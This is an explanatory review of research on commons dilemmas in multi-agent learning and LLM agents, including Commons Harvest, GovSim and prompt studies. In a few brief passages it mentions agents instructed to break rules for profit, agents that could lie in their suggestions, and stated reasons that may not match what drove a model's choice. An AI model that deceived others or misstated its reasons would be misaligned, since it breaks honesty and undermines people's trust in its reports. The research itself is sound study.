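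The first experiments used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, all of them smaller and cheaper than their makers' best models. Tuoti reports four recurring patterns of collapse:

- Cooperative Paralysis
- Defection Cascade
- Overshoot-Panic
- Hybrid Architecture Failure

Judging by the names, a Defection Cascade starts when one herder adds cows and the others follow, much as negative reciprocity and conformity spread overgrazing in the original model. Overshoot-Panic suggests that herders add too many cows and then cut back in alarm, and Cooperative Paralysis suggests that they are so careful that they stop making useful decisions. Hybrid Architecture Failure may refer to groups that combine different kinds of agent.

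If those readings are right, the patterns have different causes. A Defection Cascade could come from too little concern for the group, while panic and paralysis look more like failures of reasoning or coordination, which more concern might not fix. The written explanations could help distinguish these causes, although a model's stated reason for adding a cow may not be what led it to add one.

How soon a collapse began depended on the length of the herders' memory, whether they could communicate, and the alignment method used in the model's post-training, the later stage in which developers shape its behaviour. Tuoti does not report how often each pattern occurred or the direction of these effects, such as whether messages delay a collapse or help it spread.

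These were preliminary runs, and the library has not reviewed the model. Tuoti published three versions on 18 and 19 May 2026. Version 1.2.0 corrected a mathematical error in the baseline rule, which herders without a language model use to choose their best response to the situation. It also added the first systematic tests of how social dispositions affect the corrected baseline.

The first version's description already listed the four patterns, so Tuoti had observed them before making the correction. The error was in the rule for the other herders, so it affects any earlier comparison between those herders and the language models, including any judgement that a language model grazed more or less selfishly than the baseline. It doesn't by itself cast doubt on what the language models did.

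## Agents that learn by trial and error in the Commons Harvest game

The agents in Commons Harvest start with no knowledge of the resource or of each other and learn only from the rewards they collect, whereas Schindler's herders calculated next year's grass from an exact formula and Tuoti's language models read about the pasture in a prompt. The shared resource is an orchard instead of a pasture, and each agent moves around a grid and earns a reward of 1 for every apple it eats. Apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the game restarts.

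The original version of Commons Harvest comes from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Perolat and colleagues based it on laboratory games in which people steer a figure around a screen and earn money for what they gather. Later researchers changed the map, group size and game length, so scores from different versions aren't comparable.

### From grass to apples

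At every step, the chance that an empty place grows a new apple depends on the number of apples within two squares of it. The chance is zero if there are none, 1% if there are one or two, 5% if there are three or four, and 10% if there are five or more. An episode, or one complete game, lasts 1,000 steps.

Suppose five places form a small cross, all within two squares of each other, with no other apples nearby.

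| Apples left on the cross | Empty places | Chance that each regrows, per step | New apples per 100 steps, if the patch stays at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 5% | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5% | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 1% | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 1% | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

As with MASTOC's grass, nothing grows when the patch is full or empty. Agents that always leave three apples can pick about 100 from this cross in an episode, while agents that strip it get five.

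If an agent eats one of the last three apples and the patch stays at two, the agent gains one apple, but the patch produces seven fewer over the next 100 steps. An agent alone in the orchard would lose all seven. If twelve agents share the patch equally, the one that ate the apple loses only about 0.6 of an apple from its future harvest and comes out ahead, while the group as a whole has a net loss of six.

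Restraint is harder to learn in Commons Harvest than in the sheep game. A sheep farmer holds back by choosing a smaller number, but an agent in the orchard has to repeatedly walk past apples it could eat. The damage also comes later than the gain. Perolat and colleagues' agents discount future rewards by 1% per step, so an apple eaten 100 steps from now is worth only 37% as much as one eaten now. Each agent sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side, so it may not know what is happening elsewhere in the orchard. Because regrowth depends on nearby apples, the damage is local, and one patch can survive while the others die.

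The agents can also fire a beam that removes anyone it hits from the game for 25 steps. This tagging doesn't directly change anyone's reward, but the target can't eat during the time-out and the attacker loses time aiming. In the laboratory games, people could pay a fee to fine each other. Tagging harms only one rival and slows the harvesting of apples, unlike the extra cow that a MASTOC herder could add in revenge.

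### Four measures of a group

One agent's score is a poor guide to how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures.

| Measure | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Total reward of the group per step | 2 if the group eats 2,000 apples in 1,000 steps |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality | 1 if all get the same; about 0.08 if one of twelve agents gets everything |
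| Sustainability | The average step at which agents collect their rewards | About 500 if they eat at a steady rate all episode; about 100 if they finish everything by step 200 |
| Peace | The average number of agents not in a time-out | 12 if nobody tags anybody in a group of twelve |

Efficiency is the collective reward per step, and the other three measures cover what that total leaves out.

### Naivety, tragedy and maturity

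Each agent learned independently with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimated how much reward would follow from each of eight actions (four ways to step, two ways to turn, tagging and standing still). The agent acted entirely at random at the start of training, and the share of random actions then fell to a tenth. The rest of the time, it took the action with the highest estimate.

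When all the agents learned at once on an open map, the group went through three phases. Perolat and colleagues call the first phase, which lasted about 900 episodes, naivety. The agents wandered and ate the apples they happened to meet. They gradually learned to head for denser areas, and they stopped tagging because it brought them no benefit. Apples stayed plentiful, and the group's total harvest was close to its highest level in the whole run.

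The tragedy phase begins at about episode 900, when the agents have become so good at picking apples that the apples have no time to grow back. At the worst point, the orchard dies about halfway through each episode, and the group collects less than half as many apples as it did when its members were moving at random.

The maturity phase starts at about episode 1,500. Agents learn that tagging a rival when apples are scarce leaves more for themselves, and later they also tag when apples are plentiful. Peace keeps falling, but efficiency and sustainability climb back to slightly above their original levels because so many agents are in a time-out at any moment that fewer are left to eat, and the apples can regrow.

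Neither good phase is evidence that the agents cared about the group. At first they left apples unpicked because they were bad at finding them, and later because they kept knocking each other out of the game. Collective reward was nearly the same in both phases, so it would not be enough to distinguish the beginners from the fighters.

When Perolat and colleagues disabled tagging, the agents often used up the apples before the end of the episode, and final sustainability was considerably lower. Much of the recovery therefore depended on tagging. But after 3,000 episodes, an agent did better by tagging, no matter what the others did, so the only equilibrium was for everybody to tag, even though the group's total reward would have been highest with seven agents that didn't.

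Perolat and colleagues then gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent took over a small territory, drove the others out and harvested it sustainably. The other eleven stripped most of the remaining orchard, and the agent with the beam collected more apples than they did. This resembles Hardin's remedy of private property, except that the agent took the land by force.

Walls made territory easier to hold. On a map whose regions each had a single entrance, the first agent to learn how to guard one could take most of the rewards for a long time, and equality fell. Its rivals eventually caught up if the regions were equally rich, but never did if one region had denser apples. On maps with extra entrances or no walls, learning first brought no such advantage.

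### Rewarding every agent for the group's apples

Designers can also change what the agents learn from instead of changing the orchard. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with five agents on Harvest and on a related game, Cleanup. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody keeps a nearby river clean. Cleaning earns nothing, and an agent can't eat apples while it is at the river. Cleanup is therefore a public-goods problem, where agents are tempted to let others do the work, while in Harvest they are tempted to take too much.

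Each agent received its own reward plus a fixed multiple of the other agents' rewards. The best multiple in both games was 0.85, which gives the same weights as keeping 23% of one's reward and dividing the rest equally among the other four. The groups' totals rose in both games, but the rewards were extremely unequal. In Cleanup, Jaques and colleagues found no solution in which the group's total exceeded 20 and every agent earned more than zero. The collective reward doesn't depend on who eats the apples, so the agents had no reason to take turns at the river.

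In Harvest, one agent sometimes never learned to collect apples, and the group's total went up because one fewer agent was harvesting. A designer who looked only at the total would have counted this failure as a success. Jaques and colleagues discarded every run in which this happened, as earlier researchers had done.

"Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning" mainly proposes an extra reward for influence. An agent earns it when its action leads another agent to behave differently from how that agent would have behaved, on average, if the first had acted differently. Selfish learners of that period fell short, as the final reward totals show.

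| What the agents learned from (2018) | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 89 | 485 |
| Own reward, with a penalty for inequality | 275 | 750 |
| Own reward plus influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Own reward plus influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Own reward plus influence, predicted by each agent | 392 | 588 |

No version was best at both games. Influence also doesn't necessarily serve the common good, since an agent can change its neighbours' behaviour by getting in their way. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge this for influence through actions, but argue that messages are safer because a listener can ignore a message that doesn't help it.

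*SocialJax* reports newer figures for agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), now a standard algorithm, which changes an agent's policy in small steps using its most recent games. The experiments varied how much another agent's apple was worth to an agent compared with its own. The orchard layout called "Open" has no rooms. "Closed" has two rooms with one entrance each, and "Partnership" has two rooms with two entrances each, so guarding a room there takes two agents.

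| Worth of another agent's apple | Harvest, Open | Harvest, Closed | Harvest, Partnership | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67 | 71 | 69 | 0 |
| A quarter of one's own | 70 | 191 | 136 | 1,260 |
| Half | 283 | 311 | 292 | 1,780 |
| Three quarters | 393 | 323 | 328 | 1,310 |
| The same | 420 | 338 | 342 | 970 |

On the open map, full sharing raised the total sixfold, while sharing at a quarter weight barely changed it. A small amount of sharing had more effect when the map had walls. A single selfish agent can ruin the open map by eating the last apple in one patch after another. In the closed version, it first has to find the door to the second room, and it takes more than one such agent to do severe damage.

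In Cleanup, agents collected little more than half as much with full sharing as with a half weight. One likely reason is the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which action earned a reward. If an agent cleans part of the river, an extra apple may grow later, and when another agent eats it, the shared reward goes up by one. But the shared reward also goes up for every other apple eaten, so the cleaner has trouble detecting the small, delayed effect of its own work. An idle agent also receives the same reward as the cleaner, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. Agents that value their own apples more than other agents' have a clearer signal to learn from. The difference reward is another way to address the credit assignment problem.

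Too much concern for others can also harm the group. *SocialJax* also tested agents trained to prefer outcomes in which others earned more than they did. At the most altruistic setting on the open map, about 38 apples remained, compared with 24 under full sharing, but the group's total was only 255 instead of 420. Agents left apples for one another, and nobody ate them. The result was similar to the MASTOC runs in which a handful of cows grazed a nearly untouched pasture.

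*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) addresses the unequal returns by replacing the sum of rewards with a formula whose value falls when rewards are unequal. With equal weights on two agents and a moderate setting for fairness, the formula gives each agent 10 for returns of 10 and 10, but only 7.5 for returns of 15 and 5. The agents apply it to the rewards that follow an action, so later rewards can count towards the value of cleaning the river. In both Harvest and Cleanup, these agents collected more in total than selfish agents or agents with a simple aversion to inequality, and shared it more equally. Wei and colleagues found that altruism led agents to contribute and fairness made the contributions mutual.

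### How much an agent can keep

Willis and colleagues, who proposed reward transfers, measured how large the transfers have to be in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They used PPO to train up to seven agents in Commons Harvest, a game from the Melting Pot test suite, with six patches of apples and episodes of 2,000 steps.

The researchers began with one agent and added the others one at a time, with 9,000 episodes of training at each stage. The lone agent collected more than any group did. With two, three or four selfish agents, results stayed good in all five repeats of the experiment. With five agents the results collapsed, and they stayed bad with six and seven. The agents raced to eat everything, and nothing grew back. Each agent bears a quarter of the damage it does in a group of four, but only a fifth in a group of five. Somewhere between those two shares,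 overharvesting became rewarding enough for the agents to learn it.

Willis and colleagues then took the seven selfish agents and made them share more and more of their rewards.

| Share of own reward each agent keeps | Group's total | Spread between repeats (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 208 | 231 |
| 33% | 295 | 171 |
| 29% | 540 | 45 |
| 25% | 510 | 48 |
| 22% | 524 | 30 |

They estimate that the self-interest level is between 29% and 33% because of the jump between those two values. An agent that keeps 29% still values its own apple two and a half times as much as another agent's. Under full sharing, it would keep a seventh, or 14%.

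The collapse at five agents suggests that seven agents could keep more than the measured 29% and still cooperate. If only the balance of gain and damage mattered, seven agents that each kept 57% would be no more tempted to overharvest than four selfish ones, because each would keep four sevenths of the gain and bear a seventh of the damage. Part of the difference is probably that these agents had already learned to strip the orchard, and no agent can restore it alone. When Willis and colleagues instead trained agents that had never met another player, the group learned to cooperate even when each kept slightly more than the measured level, though more slowly. Agents apparently have to share more if they have already learned to overharvest.

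Even the best groups collected less than a lone agent. When rewards were fully shared, all seven agents would have earned more if one had harvested with the policy it learned alone while the other six stood in an empty corner. Sharing had removed the conflict between their incentives, so the remaining shortfall was a failure of coordination, or of reasoning in the broad sense.

In Cleanup, agents could keep between 25% and 29% of their own rewards. In a recorded game after the training with transfers, one agent spent all its time cleaning and ate no apples. Its reward came from its share of the other agents' apples, which selfish partners would not have given it.

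These percentages depend on the game and the training. In *SocialJax*'s open orchard, agents that valued another's apple at half as much as their own reached only two thirds of the best total, although in Melting Pot valuing it at two fifths was enough. The maps, the amount of training and the rules for deciding when a result is good enough all differ.

The two studies also differ on what kind of dilemma the orchard is. Willis and colleagues mixed trained selfish agents with trained cooperators and found that an agent got more reward by being selfish, however many of the others cooperated, which fits Dawes's strict definition. In *SocialJax*, an agent did better by cooperating if all the others did, and its only reason to be selfish was the fear that others would be. If that fear is the whole problem, agents may need only a reason to trust each other, but the rewards have to change if selfishness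 always brings more, because trust then makes selfishness even more rewarding.

### Contracts and suggestions

A reward transfer applies to everything an agent earns, however it earns it. The formal contracts in *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) are more selective, because a payment can depend on the particular actions the agents take together. In the orchard, a contract could make any agent that eats one of the last three apples in a patch pay the others more than the reward of 1 it gains, while an agent that eats only from full patches would pay nothing.

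Such a contract targets the harmful act directly, and according to the paper's subtitle, formal contracts "mitigate social dilemmas" among learning agents. Willis and colleagues object that payments tied to actions complicate the problem, because the agents need a payment for every combination of actions in every situation. A fixed transfer requires only one number, agreed in advance, though in Commons Harvest that number has to be large.

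In *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing*, Jin, Wei and Montana (2025) looked for a method that would neither change agents' rewards nor require agents to reveal them. Each agent learns its own policy and what it would like every other agent to do. It sends the others these preferences as suggested probabilities for their actions. Every agent then tries to increase its own reward, but is penalised in training when its behaviour moves further from what the others suggest. An agent in the orchard would suggest that its neighbours leave the last apples alone, and they would suggest the same to it.

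Jin and colleagues tested suggestion sharing on small versions of Harvest and Cleanup adapted from the contract study, with episodes of 100 steps, and on two other games. They compared it with five other methods. In three of these, agents shared either their estimates of future reward or their policy parameters. The fourth trained the agents with a central estimate of total reward, and the fifth gave them an extra "moral" reward for acts such as leaving an apple uneaten. Over five runs of each method, suggestion sharing matched or beat the three sharing methods and sometimes beat the central one. The method with the moral reward did best in one game. When Jin and colleagues removed the penalty for ignoring suggestions, performance dropped sharply. They did not compare suggestion sharing with formal contracts.

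Each agent's suggestions are selfish, proposing whatever would raise its own reward. The penalty, which the designer builds into every agent's training, makes agents take the group into account. An owner seeking an advantage could remove the penalty from one agent and let it ignore the others. That agent could also lie in its suggestions, though Jin and colleagues assume that none do. Privacy is only partial, because agents still reveal how likely they were to take each action in the situations they met. Each agent also needs one policy network for itself and one for each of the others, so ten agents need a hundred networks.

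### Learning the reward from whole games

All of these methods need somebody to decide in advance what a good action is worth. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, from August 2026, only requires a judgement about which of two complete games went better for the group. Its method, Multi-Agent Reward Prediction (MARP), has three steps that repeat throughout training:

1. The agents play, and a program scores each game on a measure such as efficiency or equality.
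2. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give a number to each action an agent takes in a given view of the orchard. Its training pushes the total of these numbers for the better game above the total for the worse one.
3. The agents learn from the predicted numbers instead of from the apples they eat.

The reward model gives each game a total and uses the difference between two totals to estimate the probability that one game was better. If the totals are 12 and 10, the estimated probability that the first game was better is 88%. By comparing enough games, the model learns which actions tend to appear in the good ones. It learned to give a lower reward for an isolated apple only in the variant that used the combined record of all the agents in a game. Agents in the other variant, which used one agent's record at a time, still learned to harvest sustainably.

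The baseline PPO agents learned from the ordinary reward of 1 per apple. They began overharvesting and never stopped, whatever settings the experimenters chose and however long the agents trained. Under both variants of MARP, agents using the same algorithm stopped overharvesting and settled into a stable, cooperative harvest. In the variant that learned from single agents' records, equality fell steadily when the target was efficiency alone. When the target was efficiency multiplied by equality, the tragedy of the commons at first worsened, but the group ended with high scores on both measures.

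The PPO result also limits what can be concluded from the 2017 recovery. Perolat and colleagues had suggested that trial-and-error learning might sometimes be enough to save a commons, without negotiation or advanced reasoning. The MARP experiments reproduced their three phases with DQN, the original algorithm, but not with PPO, although the agents could tag each other in both cases. The suggested explanation is that DQN keeps learning from stored past experience, so games from before the collapse can still affect an agent's policy. PPO learns from recent games, which contain only stripped orchards once every agent overharvests. Nobody has tested that explanation directly in the orchard, but the result does show that the recovery depends on how the agents learn as well as on what they are rewarded for. Selfish PPO agents also overharvested in *SocialJax* and in Willis and colleagues' larger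 groups.

MARP has its own limits. The experiments cover one game with similar agents, and they used a formula instead of human judges to compare playthroughs. Human judges would disagree with each other and change their minds. Giving a long playthrough a single verdict also makes it hard to detect a rare but important act, such as eating the last apple in a patch. The designer still has to choose the measure.

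In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) also had teams of language models play Commons Harvest, and every team eventually used up the apples.

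## Language models as shepherds in the GovSim pasture

In GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, language models read the rules of a shared pasture in plain English, choose how many flocks to graze, and discuss the result with the other shepherds. They don't have to steer through an orchard or learn from rewards. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents the same problem as a lake of fish, a pasture, and a river that factories pollute, all with the same arithmetic. A GovSim shepherd can strip the land in a single month, while the herders in MASTOC-LLM change their herds by one cow at a time.

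### Ten flocks or twenty

Five shepherds share a pasture that holds at most 100 hectares of grass. Every month, each shepherd privately chooses how many flocks to bring, from 0 to 100. A flock eats one hectare and earns its owner $1,000, the cost of the feed it would otherwise need. The remaining grass then doubles, up to the limit of 100. If the pasture falls below 5 hectares, it collapses permanently. A game lasts twelve months.

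If each shepherd brings ten flocks, the flocks eat half the grass and the remaining half grows back to 100. The shepherds can repeat this every month and earn $120,000 each in a year. If each brings twenty, the flocks strip the pasture in the first month and the shepherds earn $20,000 each. The table shows what happens if all five shepherds bring the same number every month for as long as the grass lasts.

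| Flocks per shepherd | Month in which the grass runs out | Each shepherd's income for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | never | $96,000 |
| 10 | never | $120,000 |
| 11 | 4 | $39,000 |
| 12 | 3 | $32,000 |
| 15 | 2 | $25,000 |
| 20 | 1 | $20,000 |

A slightly greedy group loses much more than a cautious one. Grazing one flock too many per shepherd reduces each shepherd's income for the year by two thirds, while grazing two too few reduces it by only a fifth.

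The pasture meets the test for a social dilemma used in the ten-herder example. Suppose each of the five shepherds brings ten flocks, and then one adds an eleventh. The extra flock earns that shepherd $1,000 but eats a hectare that would have become two by next month, so the group has to give up two flocks to restore the pasture. If they share that cut equally, the overgrazer loses $400 and is still $600 ahead, while the group as a whole is $1,000 worse off. A selfish shepherd might still hold back, because the others see everyone's flock numbers each month and can respond.

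### How the 2024 models did

In each game, five copies of one model played the shepherds. Every month, a program gave each copy the rules, its memories of earlier months and the amount of grass, and asked it to think step by step. After the grazing, a moderator announced how many flocks each shepherd had brought, and the shepherds discussed it. Each then noted anything to remember for later months.

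Piatti and colleagues tested models ranging from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, running five games per model in each version. GPT-4o did best overall, keeping the resource from collapsing for the full year in 53% of its games.

| Model | Lake survived the year | Pasture survived the year | River survived the year | Average income per shepherd on the pasture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
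| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | $57,900 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | $99,200 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | $23,100 |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | $27,800 |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | $21,900 |
| The other eleven models | 0% | 0% | 0% | $20,000 |

The eleven models in the bottom row, which include GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3-70B, stripped the pasture in the first month of every game. Each cell covers only five games, so one game accounts for 20 percentage points and small differences mean little. But some differences between versions of the game are large. Claude 3 Opus kept the pasture alive in four out of five games but killed the river in the first month every time.

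A group can survive and still harvest too little. GPT-4o's fishermen never let the lake collapse, but they caught only 59% of what it could have yielded, compared with 91% for GPT-4-turbo. In one recorded conversation, after the group had safely caught 49 tons, a fisherman suggested a limit of 40 as a precaution. On the pasture, the same limit would mean eight flocks each, or $24,000 less per shepherd over the year.

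### Conversation and a greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues then removed the conversation for four of the better models. The share of individual choices above the sustainable level rose by 22 percentage points. Average survival time fell by only about a month, a difference that could be due to chance.

That average combines opposite effects across models in the pasture. Without conversation, Claude 3 Opus lasted 2.3 months instead of 10.2, and GPT-4o lasted 4.0 instead of 6.6. GPT-4-turbo and Qwen-110B, which lost the pasture early even with conversation, lasted about a month longer without it. Conversation seems to help a group that can already work out a sensible limit and needs everyone to accept it, but not a group in which nobody proposes the right limit.

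Most of the talk was about agreeing on limits or sharing information. Only about 1% consisted of excuses or attempts at punishment, and the shepherds had no means of fining or excluding anyone. (Later researchers added elected leaders and sanctions.)

In another experiment, four copies of GPT-4o had three months to establish a routine before a fifth joined. Piatti and colleagues instructed the newcomer to make money, break rules if necessary, and not care whether the resource survived. Across the three versions of the game, the share of games that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%. The pasture collapsed in every game, although the lake always survived. The pasture lasted 4.4 months on average, so it usually collapsed soon after the newcomer began grazing in the fourth month.

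The newcomer sometimes gave in to pressure. In one conversation from the lake scenario, it had taken 40 of the 80 tons caught that month, and when the others objected, it offered to discuss a more balanced plan. This makes the newcomer a mild test of greed, since a determined overgrazer would have ignored the objections.

### Asking what would happen if everybody did it

People sometimes judge whether an action is acceptable by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Philosophers and psychologists call this universalization, and the idea goes back at least to Kant. Piatti and colleagues added it to the shepherds' memories as a single sentence. When there are 100 hectares of grass, the shepherds learn from it that if each of them brings more than 10 flocks, there will be less grass next month. The program recalculates the 10-flock threshold as the amount of grass changes.

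The sentence lengthened survival by about four months on average across the three versions and raised each agent's yearly income by the equivalent of $29,000. Its effect varied widely in the pasture version.

| Model | Months survived without the sentence | Months survived with it | Games lasting the full year with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.6 | 12 | 100% |
| Qwen-110B | 3.2 | 12 | 100% |
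| GPT-4 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 40% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.0 | 10.4 | 60% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 | 6.6 | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |

With the added sentence, GPT-4o's shepherds earned nearly the full $120,000 each. The sentence did not help Llama-3-70B on the pasture, although it let the model sustain both the lake and the river in every game.

The sentence didn't change what the shepherds earned or tell them to care about each other. A selfish shepherd who learned that the limit was ten could still have brought fifteen. The improvement therefore suggests that many of the models had been failing to reason about the pasture rather than knowingly sacrificing it.

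But the sentence gives the shepherds both a way of thinking (what if everyone did this?) and the answer to a calculation (ten flocks). Part of the gain may come from models copying the number, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the reasoning.

### Foresight, or forgetting the other four

Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the models' inability to foresee what greedy choices do to the group over time. Besides the effect of universalization, their evidence comes from four sets of 150 short problems for each model. The problems asked a model to:

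- predict next month's grass from this month's grazing
- choose how many flocks to bring, without talking to anyone
- calculate the largest sustainable number of flocks if everyone brings the same number
- calculate that number without being told to assume equal herds

Models that did well on any of the four problems also tended to survive longer. The link was strongest for the second problem, where scores accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. A strong link is expected there because that problem is almost the same as the first month of the game. More capable models would also tend to do better at both the problems and the game, even if skill at the problems did not itself help them survive.

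Some results fit the explanation poorly because the models could calculate the limit but didn't apply it to their own decisions. Claude 3 Opus calculated the river's limit correctly in all 150 problems that told it to assume equal production, yet it made the river collapse in the first month of every game. Llama-3-70B found the pasture's limit 97% of the time under the same assumption, but never chose a sustainable number when asked simply how many flocks to bring.

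In a more recent experiment, *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim with five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized model released in February 2026. They removed the conversation and turned off the model's extended thinking mode. In the first month on the pasture, overgrazers under an ordinary reasoning prompt typically made the mistake of asking for half the grass, or 50 flocks.

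Fifty hectares is the right answer for a shepherd who has the pasture to itself, because the pasture then grows back completely. These agents accounted for next month's grass but didn't divide the harvest by five. If all five make that mistake, they ask for 250 hectares when only 100 exist. Universalization is well suited to correcting this failure to reason about the group, because it makes each agent consider what the others will take.

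Agents made a different mistake when the prompt told them to predict the others' choices first. They expected heavy grazing and took more before the others could, which helped cause the overgrazing they had predicted. Better foresight about the grass wouldn't fix this, because an agent that expects the grass to disappear has little reason to save it.

### A better prompt and an occasional slip

Yuan and colleagues proposed a prompt that directs each agent to reason about the situation instead of the other agents' intentions. The agent first decides whether all the agents are using the same resource or each already has a separate part. It then decides whether the task requires the agents to act together, divide something or take turns. On the pasture, this should lead each agent to divide the sustainable harvest by five and bring ten flocks.

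They tested seven prompts, with 50 games each on the lake, pasture and river. The table shows four of the prompts. Survival means the average share of the twelve months that the resource lasted, so even a group that strips the pasture in the first month scores 8%. These figures aren't comparable with the 2024 survival rates, which count only games that lasted the whole year.

| Prompt | Lake survival | Pasture survival | River survival | Pasture income as a share of ten flocks each all year |
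|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 47% | 21% | 12% | 22% |
| Predict the others, then respond | 63% | 20% | 14% | 24% |
| Reject choices that rest on an arbitrary convention | 84% | 50% | 44% | 43% |
| Theory of Scene | 99% | 72% | 85% | 42% |

The new prompt kept the pasture alive longest but earned no more than the third prompt in the table. Shepherds given the new prompt brought a total of about 29 flocks a month while the grass lasted, well below the sustainable 50. When Yuan and colleagues removed the question about who owns the resource, average survival across the three versions fell from 85% to 58%. Without the question, agents tended to divide all the grass by five, giving twenty flocks each, instead of dividing only half of it.

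The full prompt sometimes produced the same error. In games of up to 120 months, half the pasture groups had collapsed by month 12. They usually grazed almost exactly half the grass, until one month they divided the whole pasture among themselves and destroyed it. If the risk is the same every month, making this error in about 6% of months is enough to end half the games within a year. A group's behaviour in an average month is therefore a poor predictor of whether its pasture will last.

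Larger groups made the problem harder. Yuan and colleagues kept the pasture at 100 hectares and raised the number of shepherds from 5 to 100. The new prompt maintained its survival rate with up to 20 shepherds, when each can sustainably bring two and a half flocks. With 100, the fair share is half a flock, but shepherds can only bring whole flocks. Half of them must bring one and the other half none, and they have to decide who does which without talking.

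These results show that a newer model can still exhaust the pasture under an ordinary prompt, and that a different prompt can improve its results without further training. They come from a mid-sized model with its thinking mode off, so they don't establish how the strongest models of late 2026 would manage the pasture.

### What a good score means

Most models did worse on the pasture than on the lake, even though Hardin's story of the tragedy of the commons is about a pasture. All seven of the prompts Yuan and colleagues tested did best on the lake, as did four of the five models in 2024 that kept any resource alive for a year. These results are some evidence against the possibility that high scores come from recognising the story, which is common in training text.

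Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier because the model has to track only fish, while the pasture involves both grass and sheep. That may be partly right, but it doesn't explain why Claude 3 Opus did better on the pasture. The lake may also be easier because models have seen many worked examples about sustainable fishing. In one of Yuan and colleagues' lake games, an agent described the fish as following a logistic curve, like the grass in MASTOC, but the fish in GovSim double up to a limit. With the agent's figures, a logistic curve would have put the largest sustainable catch at 25 tons. The agent still asked for ten tons, its correct share of the 50 tons that the doubling rule allows. It may have remembered the kind of answer that fits a fishing problem instead of working it out from the rules.

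An agent that understood the arithmetic and cared equally about the group in all three settings should do about equally well in each. The large differences suggest that a model's score in one setting is weak evidence that it generally tends to protect shared resources.

The instructions also give the shepherds a selfish reason for restraint. Piatti and colleagues state the rules in full, give a worked example of the grass growing back, and tell every shepherd to maximise its own income over the long term. The score therefore can't show whether shepherds who bring ten flocks each are acting for the group or following that last instruction intelligently.

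A selfish shepherd has even more reason to hold back when the others are copies of the same model. If it expects them to reason as it does, it can treat its choice as a choice for all five, and grazing ten flocks then serves it better than grazing twenty. Morri and colleagues' coordinator gives its players a similar belief, which is false for them but may be nearly true among copies of one model. Yuan and colleagues' prompt tells the agents directly that they read the same scene and reason alike. The team tested groups of different models on a separate task but not on the pasture, where a model from another company might divide the grass differently.

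Even describing the agents' relationships can change the result. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of how the agents regarded, trusted or responded to one another, without changing the rules or the conversation format. They used GovSim's lake version with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and LLaMA-3.3-70B. In groups of three, friendly descriptions led to clearly better results than hostile ones in 10 of 12 comparisons.

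Describing relationships as friendly didn't reliably improve scores over giving no description. In groups of five, GPT-4.1's score hardly changed, LLaMA-3.3-70B's often improved, and the other two models did better in some arrangements and worse in others. Calling every relationship neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons among groups of three. A GovSim score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and two studies may disagree only because they word the prompt differently. Shen and colleagues recommend comparing any prompt that describes relationships with a version that leaves them out.

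### Hundreds of agents with different instructions

Real users would not all give their agents the same goal. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when some agents are told to serve the group and others to serve themselves. They used three relatively small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, at low reasoning effort.

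Each model wrote a strategy in words and then turned it into a short program, which played the game without the model deciding each round. This makes it practical to simulate groups of hundreds, and a user can read the program before using it on a shared resource. The instructions asked for either a selfish strategy or a collective one, described with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial".

Their common-pool game has a central choice similar to GovSim's. In each of 20 rounds, a player takes either a restrained share or twice as much. If everyone is restrained, they take half the stock and it grows back, but if everyone takes double from a full stock, nothing is left. On a 100-hectare pasture with five players, each would choose between ten flocks and twenty. Players can't talk, and they see only how many others were restrained in the previous round.

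When every strategy in a group was collective, Claude's and GPT's groups did well at all sizes from 4 to 256. Gemini's groups of four did well with any mix of collective and selfish strategies, but in groups of 64, even an all-collective Gemini group reached only the midpoint between the worst and best possible outcomes. Instructions to act collectively were not enough, because the program also had to respond sensibly to what a large group was doing.

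Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who started with a mixture of models and instructions. Over 2,000 generations, users could switch to the model and instruction of someone who had earned more.

| Group size | Users with collective instructions at the end | Group's result, from worst possible (0%) to best possible (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 91% |
| 64 | 19% | 15% |

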